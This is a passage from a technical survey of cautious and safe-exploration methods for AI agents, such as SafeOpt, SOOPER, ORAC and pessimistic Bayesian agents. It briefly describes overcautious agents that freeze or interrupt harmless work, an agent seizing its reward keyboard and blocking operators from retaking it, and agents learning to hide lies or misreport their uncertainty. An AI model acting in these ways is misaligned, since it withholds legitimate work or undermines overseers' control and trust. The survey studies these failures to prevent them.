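| May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit when unsure | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The changes are relative to the instructions that didn't mention quitting. Proprietary models gained more in safety, 0.64 on average, but some also lost more helpfulness. A colleague who didn't know the details of the experiment wrote the stricter instruction, so the researchers hadn't tuned it to the test.

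It isn't clear that quitting caused the improvement, because the stricter instruction also prompts the model to reason about risk, and the experiment didn't test an instruction that urged caution without offering the option to quit. The small loss in helpfulness may also depend on the tasks. Stopping often prevents harm on a benchmark full of risky requests, but an overcautious model doing routine office work would mostly interrupt harmless jobs.

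In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) had their agent work out for itself when and how to be cautious, using its uncertainty about the reward, which they represented with an ensemble of neural networks. They trained its policy with a *k-of-N* method, which draws N possible reward functions from the agent's beliefs and optimizes for the k under which the policy does worst. The agent maximizes average reward if k equals N, and comes close to planning for the worst case if k is 1 and N is large.

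In the earlier lava example, a little pessimism is enough to make the agent avoid the lava. The route through it scores 8 less, 2 more or 12 more than the way around, with equal probability, so an agent that maximizes average reward takes it. With k = 1 and N = 2, the agent instead judges the route by the worse of two draws, which averages −2.4, so it goes around.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues designed a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour became less and less obvious. Their agent behaved cautiously in all of them without task-specific safety information or tuning. This helps answer the worry that designers must specify a safe fallback for every situation. However, the agent relies on an ensemble, and an ensemble can't reveal errors that its members share.

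### Should advanced AI be this cautious?

Plaut argues that developers have no good alternative to an agent that recognizes its own uncertainty and asks for help. They can't train a system on every situation it will meet, partly because the world keeps changing. They also can't rely on it to generalize correctly, because the training data may not contain the answer. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision could catch the mistake, but it becomes impractical with many systems, and people may react too slowly. An AI supervisor may also fail to generalize correctly.

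Cohen's argument concerns more powerful systems. Suppose an agent gets its reward from operators who type a number into a computer. Its experience fits two hypotheses equally well. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in the other, it depends on which keys somebody presses. An agent that takes the second hypothesis seriously has a reason to seize the keyboard, and perhaps to stop anyone from taking it back. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would leave the operators dissatisfied. Cohen thinks pessimism would prevent the takeover with a much lower β than the theorem needs. He and Hutter stress that the argument is informal and that such reassurances should meet a higher standard of proof than warnings.

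Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed with Cohen's post. He considers it an underrated point that avoiding extinction might only require AI systems not to do drastic things in new situations, and that risk aversion is one way to achieve this. He notes that inverse reward design also gets its safety from risk-averse planning. But the method uses no information about what people value, and Shah doubts that any such method can be both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

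Cohen had already conceded much of this. He wrote that an agent pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety might never become much better than a human, and that it would need more observations before it began to act. Any practical version would have to approximate the exact reasoning, which might ruin the safety guarantees. One approximation he suggested is an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look foolish.

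Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about usefulness at moderate levels of pessimism. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. If so, an agent with β = 0.99 could outperform people by using those patterns. But as the earlier calculation shows, β = 0.99 may be far too low for the theorem to guarantee anything. Their case for usefulness and their proof of safety therefore apply to quite different agents, which is close to what Shah suspected.

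#### Does caution block new ideas?

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI. In *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a powerful agent will find and exploit the strange outputs that a reward model gives for unfamiliar inputs. Penalizing unfamiliar inputs could reduce this exploitation, but he says it would also stop the agent from coming up with new ideas and unconventional solutions.

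Roger Dearnaley replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that a penalty based on remaining uncertainty doesn't have this drawback. As a rule of thumb, he suggested subtracting five standard deviations from the estimated reward, where the standard deviation reflects what the agent still doesn't know. Suppose a new idea has an estimated reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the usual method has an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The new idea scores −5 and the usual method scores 1.5, so the agent stays with the usual method. If small experiments then cut the new idea's standard deviation to 1 and leave its estimate at 10, it scores 5 and the agent adopts it.

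The agent then has a reason to look for safe ways to test promising ideas. According to Dearnaley, this requires a second kind of feedback, on how worthwhile it is to investigate an idea cautiously. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide this, because its feedback is a single number for how good an action was.

Caution doesn't have to block new ideas. A fixed penalty on everything outside the training data would block them, but a penalty that shrinks with evidence only delays them. Some ideas can only be tried at full scale, though, so the agent can't gather evidence from a small trial first. An agent may also be unable to learn whether people would approve of a result unless someone tells it.

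Dearnaley goes further and calls this form of the problem solved, citing Smith and Winkler's work on the optimizer's curse. That seems too strong, because their adjustment can't correct an error that every hypothesis in the agent's set shares, and advanced AI might find such errors.

#### Confusion, conflict and paralysis

In an earlier proposal, *Conservatism in Neocortex-like AGIs* (Byrnes, 2020), an AI would stop and ask when it is confused or conflicted, as a human assistant might, rather than whenever something is unfamiliar. The AI is confused if two parts of its world model that have both predicted well in the past now make opposite predictions. It is conflicted if it expects a high reward from one part of a plan and a very low one from another. Byrnes thinks developers could detect both by monitoring the algorithm, even without understanding what the confusion is about.

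The rule for combining the parts of a plan then determines how cautious the AI is. Suppose a plan has three parts with predicted rewards of +9, +2 and −6. If the plan's value is the highest of these, the AI strongly favors going ahead. If it is the average, about 1.7, the AI favors going ahead only weakly. If it is the lowest, one bad part is enough to stop the plan. In CoinRun, the rule of asking for help when the top action's probability was low was a crude detector of this sort of conflict, and it did better than the novelty detectors.

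Byrnes sees the threshold as a difficulty because the AI can't do anything if the detector is too sensitive, and misses important warnings if it isn't sensitive enough. One commenter worried that a strict veto would be paralysing because almost every action has some remote chance of a bad outcome, and suggested weighting losses more heavily than gains instead. Another pointed out that doing nothing can be the worst option. When every plan looks bad, it might be better to keep options open, gather information and talk to the people involved.

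Byrnes replied that he had been thinking of a period when people don't yet trust the AI. An AI free to preserve its options might do more harm than one that freezes. But he agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for AI.

#### The cost of asking and the dishonest agent

Asking can also take too much of the supervisor's time. If one person supervises a hundred agents that each make a thousand decisions a day, and each agent asks about 1% of them, the supervisor gets a thousand questions a day. At two minutes each, these would take 33 hours to answer. At Mentee's rate of 6.7% on the small grid, there would be 6,700 questions a day. The theorems guarantee that the rate goes to zero, but not that it does so before the supervisor gives up or starts approving everything without reading it.

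Plaut accepts that one person can supervise only so many agents, but argues that in high-stakes work, people shouldn't deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do it anyway, so he also studies how agents can be cautious without a mentor. Even an agent with a mentor needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

The more serious objection is that an agent with the wrong goals might lie about how sure it is. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but says his approach is meant to be part of training, not a way to catch such agents after deployment. That training should produce an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so has something to gain from asking for help.

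In the coffee example, suppose that knocking over the vase saves effort worth 1, that there is a 30% chance the owner would count the loss as 10, and that asking reduces the payoff by 0.2. Knocking the vase over is worth 1 − 3 = −2 on average, and going around it is worth 0. If the robot asks, it knocks the vase over only if the owner doesn't mind, which is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 on average. A robot that is certain the vase is worthless gets 1 by knocking it over without asking and 0.8 by asking first, so it doesn't ask. The robot therefore has an incentive to ask only while it is uncertain, and Plaut's answer works only if training doesn't leave the agent confident in the wrong objective.

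Byrnes's main argument in the 2025 post is a reason to worry about that training. A reward that depends only on visible behaviour can't distinguish punishing a lie from punishing getting caught. He expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught, and the same could happen with reports of uncertainty. A commenter objected that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes, and that each generation of trusted AI could help oversee the next. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid counterargument to what he had written, but he still doubts the overall plan for other reasons.

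## Attraction and repulsion in one agent: exploring within safety limits

A warehouse robot may not know how much time a new route would save or how likely it is to hit a shelf along the way. It can learn both by trying the route, but a collision may do harm, while a slow trip would not. Even without a mentor to ask, the robot can seek novelty when only its reward is at stake and avoid novelty that could compromise safety.

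### Separate estimates for reward and cost

A *constrained* decision problem gives each step two numbers, a reward and a safety cost, such as 1 for every collision. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r and J_c are the expected totals of reward and cost, usually discounted, and d is the *safety budget*. If the designer subtracted cost from reward in a single score, a large enough reward could make up for any number of collisions. Under a budget it can't.

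The standard approach is to be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The agent adds the uncertainty signal u to both estimates. Because it is optimizing for high reward and low cost, the higher reward estimate attracts it to uncertain actions, while the higher cost estimate repels it. Suppose the budget is 5 and, for simplicity, u is the same for reward and cost.

| Route | Reward | Cost | u | Reward + u | Cost + u |
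|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | **7.5** | 4.5 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The agent rules out C because it might exceed the budget, then chooses B over the more familiar A. An agent pessimistic about both quantities would choose A, and one optimistic about both would choose C. If B resembles C, the agent also learns about C by trying B. Once C's u drops to 1.5, C's cost score is 4.5 and the agent can try it.

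### SafeOpt: testing at the edge of the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed this idea for choices that don't affect later ones. One of their applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern can be painful. A single function f measures both benefit and safety, and every pattern the algorithm tries must have a true value f(x) of at least h, the safety threshold.

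Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings known to be safe. It models f with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar values and gives each setting an estimate and a standard deviation. From these it computes a lower and an upper bound on f(x). It certifies a new setting x′ as safe if some certified setting x satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

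where L is the fastest rate at which f can change. Suppose h = 0, L = 1 and the setting 2.0 on a dial has a lower bound of 0.5. SafeOpt can then certify settings up to 2.5. If more tests at 2.0 raise the lower bound to 0.9, it can go up to 2.9.

SafeOpt tests only certified settings, and it chooses from two groups of them. *Expanders* are settings that would allow SafeOpt to certify more settings if their true value turned out to be at the upper bound. *Potential maximizers* are settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so they could still be the best. SafeOpt tests whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds. The lower bound therefore limits what the agent may try, and uncertainty attracts the agent within those limits. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune the controller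 of a small flying robot, and the most uncertain safe settings usually lay on the boundary of the safe set.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within a chosen tolerance of the best *reachable* setting. If settings 0 to 3 and 6 to 9 are safe but 4 and 5 are not, an agent that starts at 2 will never get to 7, even if 7 is the best setting. No algorithm that has to certify each step in this way could do better. An ordinary optimistic algorithm could find 7, but it could also test 4 and 5.

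### Exploring only where return is possible

A moving agent can also take a safe step into a place it can't return from, as when a skier glides into a valley with no lift. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define safety by whether the agent can get back. A policy is safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ. For a helicopter learning to fly, returning home means landing intact.

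Finding out whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a lower bound on the probability of return that is easy to compute. They plan with the average of all the worlds the agent considers possible and add a correction to each step, which is zero or negative:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − average P(s′))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the unknown probability of reaching s′, and E averages over the agent's beliefs about that probability.

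Suppose a rover can drive down a ledge and estimates an 80% chance that it can climb back up. The ledge is either climbable or not, so trying again doesn't help. In the average world, however, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so the rover can keep trying until it gets home, and its chance of returning is calculated as 100%. The correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. With 1.25 attempts on average, it lowers the estimate by 40 percentage points, to 60%. The true figure is 80%, so the method detects the risk of getting stuck but overstates it by a factor of two.

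The agent maximizes reward plus an ordinary exploration bonus while keeping this corrected probability above δ. Uncertainty about the terrain therefore raises the objective but makes the constraint harder to satisfy. Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a map of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend 45-degree slopes but climb only 5-degree ones. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a drop in entropy.

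| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet a 98% requirement in the average world, without the correction, did just as badly. Some caution increased exploration, but making the requirement too strict reduced it.

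*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the two ideas by requiring a rover to certify each move as safe and to keep a safe way back. In a simulation on Martian terrain, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Neither requirement was enough by itself. With only the check on each move, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path onward, and it considered every place reachable when it checked only for a way back.

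### SOOPER

Gaussian processes become slow with many observations, and the early methods suit problems with a few settings or a small map. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to neural networks and continuous control with the algorithm SOOPER. SOOPER needs a fallback policy that is safe but may perform poorly. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data.

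SOOPER trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, and uses the members' disagreement σ in two places. The first is a cautious estimate of the total cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the fallback policy from then on:

Q_c(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ_p σ(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here c is the cost of a step, and λ_p sets the degree of pessimism. Before each real action, the agent checks whether

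discounted cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(sₜ, aₜ) < d

If so, the agent takes the action its learned policy proposes. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and its model predicts a further cost of 3. Ignoring the discount, an uncertainty term of 2 brings the total to 9, so the agent takes the proposed action. If σ were twice as large, the total would be 11 and the fallback policy would act instead.

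The second use of σ is in planning, which takes place entirely inside the learned model. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

E[Σ γᵗ (r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + (λ_explore + λ_expand) σ(sₜ, aₜ))]

where r̃ is the ordinary reward until the switching rule would call in the fallback policy. At that point the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of what the fallback policy would still have earned. If that is 20 and a different safe route would earn 30, the agent learns to take the other route and avoid the switch. The bonus has two weights because exploring has two benefits. It can reveal better rewards among policies the agent already considers safe, and it can shrink the uncertainty that makes other safe policies look dangerous.

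#### The guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy SOOPER runs during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. They also compare its reward with that of the best policy that meets the constraint. Over N episodes, the total regret grows at most as

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ is the most information the agent could gain about the dynamics from roughly N log N observations. The average regret per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, so the dynamics have to be quite smooth.

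The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at rates with known limits, and the complexity of the dynamics has a known limit too.
- Random disturbances are Gaussian and add to the next state.
- The model is *calibrated*: with high probability, the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of σ of its predictions everywhere.
- The fallback policy meets the budget in every world that the agent initially considers plausible.

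The agent also returns to a starting state after each episode, and the fallback policy gives it the safe option that the Heaven or Hell problem lacked.

The safety theorem requires a very large λ_p. Its formula includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), as MOPO's penalty does, and the factor 1 + √k, where k is the number of state dimensions. With γ = 0.99 and k = 4, the product of these two factors is 297. If costs are at most 1, the calibration multiple is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ_p is about 5,900. A total disagreement of 0.002 over an episode would then use up a budget of 10.

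A limit on *expected* cost also allows individual episodes to exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states, and learning without resets, to future work.

#### Experiments and the race car

On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a fallback policy under slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it did at least as well as any other method that also met the constraint. In another test, they trained the fallback policy on two million recorded steps with MOPO, which penalizes novelty, and the agent then used a bonus to improve on that policy.

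They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. How much a collision counted against the safety budget depended on the car's speed. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Across five runs, the car ended up with about twice the fallback policy's reward and stayed within the safety budget throughout. It did so despite delays in steering and position tracking, which the theory doesn't cover.

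Further tests varied the two weights separately on a task in which a cart swings a pole upright without leaving its track. Raising λ_p made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably but slightly reduced its reward. An intermediate bonus worked best, because the agent didn't enlarge its safe region when the bonus was too small and spent too much time exploring when it was too large, though this excess mattered less as the number of episodes grew. A designer therefore needs separate weights for the two uses of σ.

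Wendl and colleagues also tested the agent on two tasks without ending simulated episodes at the switch to the fallback policy. The agent then got no signal that it had triggered the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs on both tasks.

### Optimism about cost

Pessimism about cost can keep an agent from discovering that a safe option is safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in agents that must limit their cost in the worst cases as well as on average. It uses a maze with two routes to a goal and a cost limit of 5. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but this rises to 20 if a guard is there. The long route always has a cost of 4.

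With a 15% chance of a guard, the short route costs 4.7 on average, which is within the limit, but its worst 5% of outcomes all cost 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long route. Many of the cautious agents took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think these agents overestimated the long route's cost and so never gathered the experience needed to correct the error.

Their algorithm, ORAC, explores by moving its actions toward higher values of

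(Q_R + β_R σ_R) − w × (Q_C − β_C σ_C)

Q_R is the estimated reward, Q_C is the estimated average cost in the worst cases, and each σ is the disagreement between several networks. The weight w rises when the optimistic cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose the agent wrongly estimates the long route's cost at 6, with σ_C = 1. With β_C = 2, the value McCarthy and colleagues used in the maze, the optimistic cost is 6 − 2 × 1 = 4, so the agent has reason to try the route and can then learn that its true cost is 4.

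ORAC is still averse to randomness, because Q_C describes the worst outcomes. The only uncertainty that attracts it comes from its own lack of knowledge. With a 15% chance of a guard, all ten ORAC agents learned the long route, compared with six of ten cautious agents. With a 10% chance, eight ORAC agents and three cautious agents learned it.

The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In a robot navigation task, ORAC's reward was 34.2 against 33.8 for the cautious method, a difference well within the spread between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC's reward was about 8% better, and both methods met the cost limit. On a harder navigation task with the stricter of two risk settings, both methods exceeded the limit.

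In exchange, ORAC gives up safety during training. It aims only for a safe final policy, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee safe exploration. An agent that is optimistic about a dangerous route learns how dangerous it is by taking it. That is acceptable in a simulator, but acceptable with the race car only if its owners are willing to replace it. SOOPER and ORAC differ less in how they treat uncertainty than in whether they count safety violations during training.

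*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) makes the choice depend on how much risk the user accepts. It treats a setting as safe if

estimated safety + β × standard deviation ≥ 0

and derives β from the required probability of safety. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a setting that barely passes with β = 1 has only a 16% chance of being safe. For a 95% chance, β has to be −1.64. The sign changes at 50%, so optimism is permissible only for a user who would accept a setting that is more likely unsafe than safe. In return, the agent can reach separate safe regions that SafeOpt would never find, and the paper also derives a limit on the total size of the violations.

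### How much of the safe set to explore

Methods that are pessimistic about cost differ on whether to enlarge the safe set as far as possible before pursuing reward. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes problems with both extremes. An agent that seeks only to expand the set keeps testing near the border before testing the interior, even after the set has stopped growing. An agent that seeks only the best setting stops expanding the set once that setting seems to lie well inside it, and may miss a better one outside.

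The agent in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) explores only as far as the task requires. It computes the most reward that any plausibly safe plan could earn and the least that its best certainly safe plan would earn, and it stops exploring once the gap is within the loss the user tolerates. If the two figures are 100 and 97 and the user tolerates a loss of 5, it stops, however much it still doesn't know. Until then, it carries out only plans that are safe under all plausible dynamics. It can always return to a known safe set but doesn't have to, so it can learn without resets.

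In simulated car racing and drone flight, this agent had about a tenth of the regret of one that first explored and then pursued reward. Regret was the distance from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. The two-stage agent explored for its first 500 steps in the drone task and 1,000 in the car task, and all of those steps counted toward its regret, so the size of the gap depends on how long the agents keep using what they have learned.

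In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) describe a rover that first enlarges its certified safe set until its uncertainty there is below a chosen level, and only then pursues reward, with an optimistic bonus. They compared this approach on Martian terrain with an earlier method that stops expanding the set once the best plan leads back into it. The new method earned an average reward of 0.98, had no safety violations, and finished exploring in 0.8 seconds of computing time. The earlier method earned 0.57, had one violation, and took 10.7 seconds.

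Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states against 674. It is unclear what they counted, because they describe the map as a 40-by-40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells. The two methods also estimate safety differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of expanding first.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. For Murali and colleagues' rover, the outcome of each move is known exactly and the map is finite, so the rover can finish exploring and then benefit indefinitely. Prajapat and colleagues' car has to learn how it moves at every speed and angle, most of which it will never need. SOOPER follows neither order strictly, since its single bonus rewards expansion while the agent pursues the task. Wendl and colleagues say that methods that expand first can perform arbitrarily badly while expanding.

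### If the uncertainty is too low or the fallback policy is unsafe

All guarantees of safety during learning depend on bounds that contain the true values. SafeOpt's original formula gives extremely wide bounds. Even in an easy case, with a complexity limit of 1, one unit of information gained, ten rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is about 211 standard deviations. A newer formula used by Prajapat and colleagues gives about 3.8 in the same case, but this margin increases one for one with the complexity limit, so if the right limit is 10 instead of 1, the margin should be 12.8.

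Programmers usually replace the theoretical multiplier with a constant such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut by running SafeOpt 10,000 times from random safe starting points. The algorithm tried something unsafe in 2,862 of those runs. A designer can't tune the constant on the real system, because every failed attempt would be a safety violation.

A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't currently be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on a numerical limit on the function's complexity. It proposes LoSBO, which certifies settings as safe using only a limit on the measurement noise and a limit on how fast the function can change. The Gaussian process still helps choose among certified settings, so an error in σ can waste a test but can't cause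 an unsafe setting to be certified. The designer has to know both limits, but they are easier to relate to a physical system than the limit on complexity.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts the margin during the search to meet a target rate of violations, making the margin infinite when necessary. When the assumption about the function's smoothness was wrong, SafeOpt exceeded its target of zero violations, while the new method met every target tested. The new method found better settings when the user tolerated more violations, because it then spent less time with an infinite margin.

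In SOOPER, if σ is too small, the agent calls in the fallback policy too late and gets too small a bonus for visiting places where the model is wrong. If σ is half as large as it should be everywhere, doubling the weights on σ corrects both errors. But where the networks all make the same mistake, σ is close to zero and no reasonable weight will help.

The switching rule also only lets the agent explore or hand over to the fallback policy, even when the fallback would exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the fallback policy actually costs 14. If the model predicts this correctly, the agent hands over at the first step and still exceeds the budget. If the model wrongly predicts a cost of 8, the agent also treats the remaining 2 as available for its own experiments.

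A fallback policy can also be safe from its usual starting points but unsafe from the states where the agent hands over control. A policy that drives well at low speed may not be able to rescue a car that is already sliding through a bend. SOOPER's Q_c is meant to account for this by predicting the fallback policy's cost from the state the agent would actually reach. But a policy that always drives slowly produces no data on sliding, so early in learning the model has to predict the outcome of a rescue from little or no experience. Wendl and colleagues tested three fallback policies with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER stayed within the budget with each. They had trained all three to be cautious enough for the gap between simulator and task, so the test doesn't show how SOOPER performs with a policy that is not cautious enough.

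## Setting the sign and the size of the weight

Designers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. In a small enough problem, decision theory gives the right value directly.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose an agent has N rounds left. A known action gives a reward of 1 per round. An unknown action gives either 2 in every round, with probability 0.3, or 0 in every round, with probability 0.7. Trying the unknown action once reveals which, and the agent can then switch back.

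An agent that never tries the unknown action earns N. One that tries it at once earns, on average,

0.3 × 2N + 0.7 × (N − 1) = 1.3N − 0.7

This comes to 1.9 with two rounds left and 3.2 with three, so trying pays from N = 3.

If a bad result also causes a one-off loss of L, trying is worth 0.7L less. With ten rounds left, trying is then worthwhile only if L is below about 3.3, but with a hundred rounds left, L can be nearly 42. If a bad result is permanent, so that the agent earns nothing from then on, trying is worth 0.6N and is never the better choice. If the agent can switch back after earning nothing for k rounds, it should try if k is less than three-sevenths of N.

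These totals imply a value for λ. Suppose the agent scores each action by its average reward in the next round, which is 1 for the known action and 0.6 for the unknown one, and adds λu to the unknown action's score. It chooses correctly if λu equals the average effect of trying the unknown action on the total reward from later rounds. An agent that can switch back has a 0.3 chance of getting 1 more in each of the N − 1 later rounds. If a bad result is permanent, it also has a 0.7 chance of getting 1 less in each of them.

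| After a bad result, the agent | Correct λu | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switches back | 0.3(N − 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| loses 5, then switches back | 0.3(N − 1) − 3.5 | −3.5 | −2.9 | −0.8 | 5.2 |
| earns nothing ever again | −0.4(N − 1) | 0 | −0.8 | −3.6 | −11.6 |

The agent should try the unknown action wherever the entry is above 0.4. Let u be the standard deviation of the unknown payoff, about 0.92. With ten rounds left, λ should be +2.9 for an agent that can switch back and −3.9 for one that can't, even though both have the same beliefs and the same u.

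### Why information alone never repels

The information is valuable even where the entries are negative. Suppose a mentor offers to tell the agent which kind of action it faces. The agent would then earn 2N with probability 0.3 and N otherwise, or 1.3N on average. The answer is therefore worth 0.3N, even where a bad result would be permanent. With ten rounds left, the agent in the last row should be willing to give up as much as 3 in reward to hear the answer, but it should not try the action to find out.

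The same reasoning applies to any risk-neutral agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Free information can't lower the agent's expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. If such an agent avoids something unfamiliar, it's because it expects poor outcomes there. A negative λ can also correct for the optimizer's curse, or the designer may want a risk-averse agent that gives up some average reward to avoid bad surprises.

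Exact calculations like this one are rarely possible in larger problems. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis explain in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the agent would have to search through plans that adapt to whatever it learns, and the number of these plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. A weight on u is a substitute that takes little computation.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) notes that slot-machine problems are an exception, because John Gittins found an exact score for them in 1979. An action's Gittins index is the guaranteed pay per round that the agent would value as much as having the action available. If the agent multiplies future rewards by γ per round instead of stopping after N rounds, the unknown action's index is 0.6/(1 − 0.7γ). For γ = 0.9 this is 1.62, so the exact bonus on top of the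 average of 0.6 is 1.02. For γ = 0.5 the index is 0.92, and the agent stays with the known action.

### Agents that like or dislike risk

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis build the attitude to uncertainty into what the agent maximizes. Their agent scores a policy by

(1/β) log E[exp(βV)]

where V is the policy's average reward in one possible world and E averages over the worlds the agent considers possible. For β near zero, this is approximately

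mean of V + (β/2) × variance of V

A positive β therefore attracts the agent to uncertainty, and a negative β drives it away. Hahami and colleagues' optimistic and pessimistic scores for reward models are this formula with opposite signs of β. With one round left, the unknown action in the example scores 1.07 for β = 1 and 0.30 for β = −1, and the agent tries it if β is above 0.85.

Because V is already an average, the formula adds no bonus or penalty for randomness that the agent understands. An action known to give a reward of 2 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin has V = 1 in every world, so it scores 1 whatever β is.

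O'Donoghue uses the risk-seeking half of this formula for exploration, with τ = 1/β. (His paper describes the agent as risk-neutral when τ approaches zero, but the formula makes it risk-neutral when τ is large.) Exponential utility is the only risk-sensitive utility for which the scores of independent payoffs add up. The agent can therefore plan backwards one step at a time, as usual, with a bonus added to each step's reward. If the agent's errors are normally distributed, the bonus is the variance divided by 2τ, which avoids exaggerating the uncertainty of long routes. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) builds on this approach.

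O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, lowers τ over time. For A slot machines whose payouts have standard deviation σ, the schedule and the resulting bonus for a machine with n tries are

τ = √(σ²A(1 + log t) / (4t log A)) and bonus = σ² / (2τ(n + 1))

With two machines and σ = 1, the bonus for a machine tried ten times rises from 0.23 at round 100 to 1.67 at round 10,000. For a machine used in half of all rounds, it falls from 0.05 to 0.004 over the same period. The agent becomes more risk-seeking, but its uncertainty shrinks. Its total regret, averaged over the problems it considers possible, grows roughly as √T. In tasks with L steps, the regret bound is within a factor of L of the theoretical minimum.

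The agent can instead calculate the best τ in each round. In the running example, this gives τ ≈ 0.54, and the agent tries the unknown action with a probability of 67%. Risk-seeking here substitutes for the value of information but does not depend on N, so the probability is the same whether one round remains or a thousand. With one round left, trying the unknown action loses 0.27 on average, and the agent cannot use what it learns.

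In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's grid experiment, risk-seeking agents explored too much and had higher regret, while risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. They kept β fixed, which may explain the difference from O'Donoghue's results, and they suggest changing it over time. Their second experiment, on pricing options, is hard to interpret because the results are the reverse of what the formula predicts. The agent with the weakest risk aversion, β = −0.001, was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent.

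#### Preparing for the worst plausible case

An agent may also have no single probability, such as 0.3, for an outcome. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory of *maxmin* preferences, in which a decision-maker has a set of probability judgments instead. The decision-maker works out each option's lowest expected result across the set and picks the option for which that result is highest.

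If the unknown action is good with probability p, trying it is worthwhile when N is above (1 − p)/p. A maxmin agent that considers any p from 0.1 to 0.5 possible plans for 0.1, so it starts exploring at N = 10, whereas planning for the midpoint, 0.3, would have it start at N = 3. If the range extends down to zero, it never explores.

This gives a theoretical basis for the lower confidence bound. If the set contains every possible true average within k standard errors of the estimate, the worst case is the estimate minus k standard errors, so λ = −k. This penalty shrinks more slowly than the exponential-utility penalty, which depends on the variance of the estimate. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, going from four trials to a hundred cuts the standard error from 0.5 to 0.1 and the variance of the estimate from 0.25 to 0.01. The theory doesn't determine how wide the set should be,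 so the designer still has to choose k.

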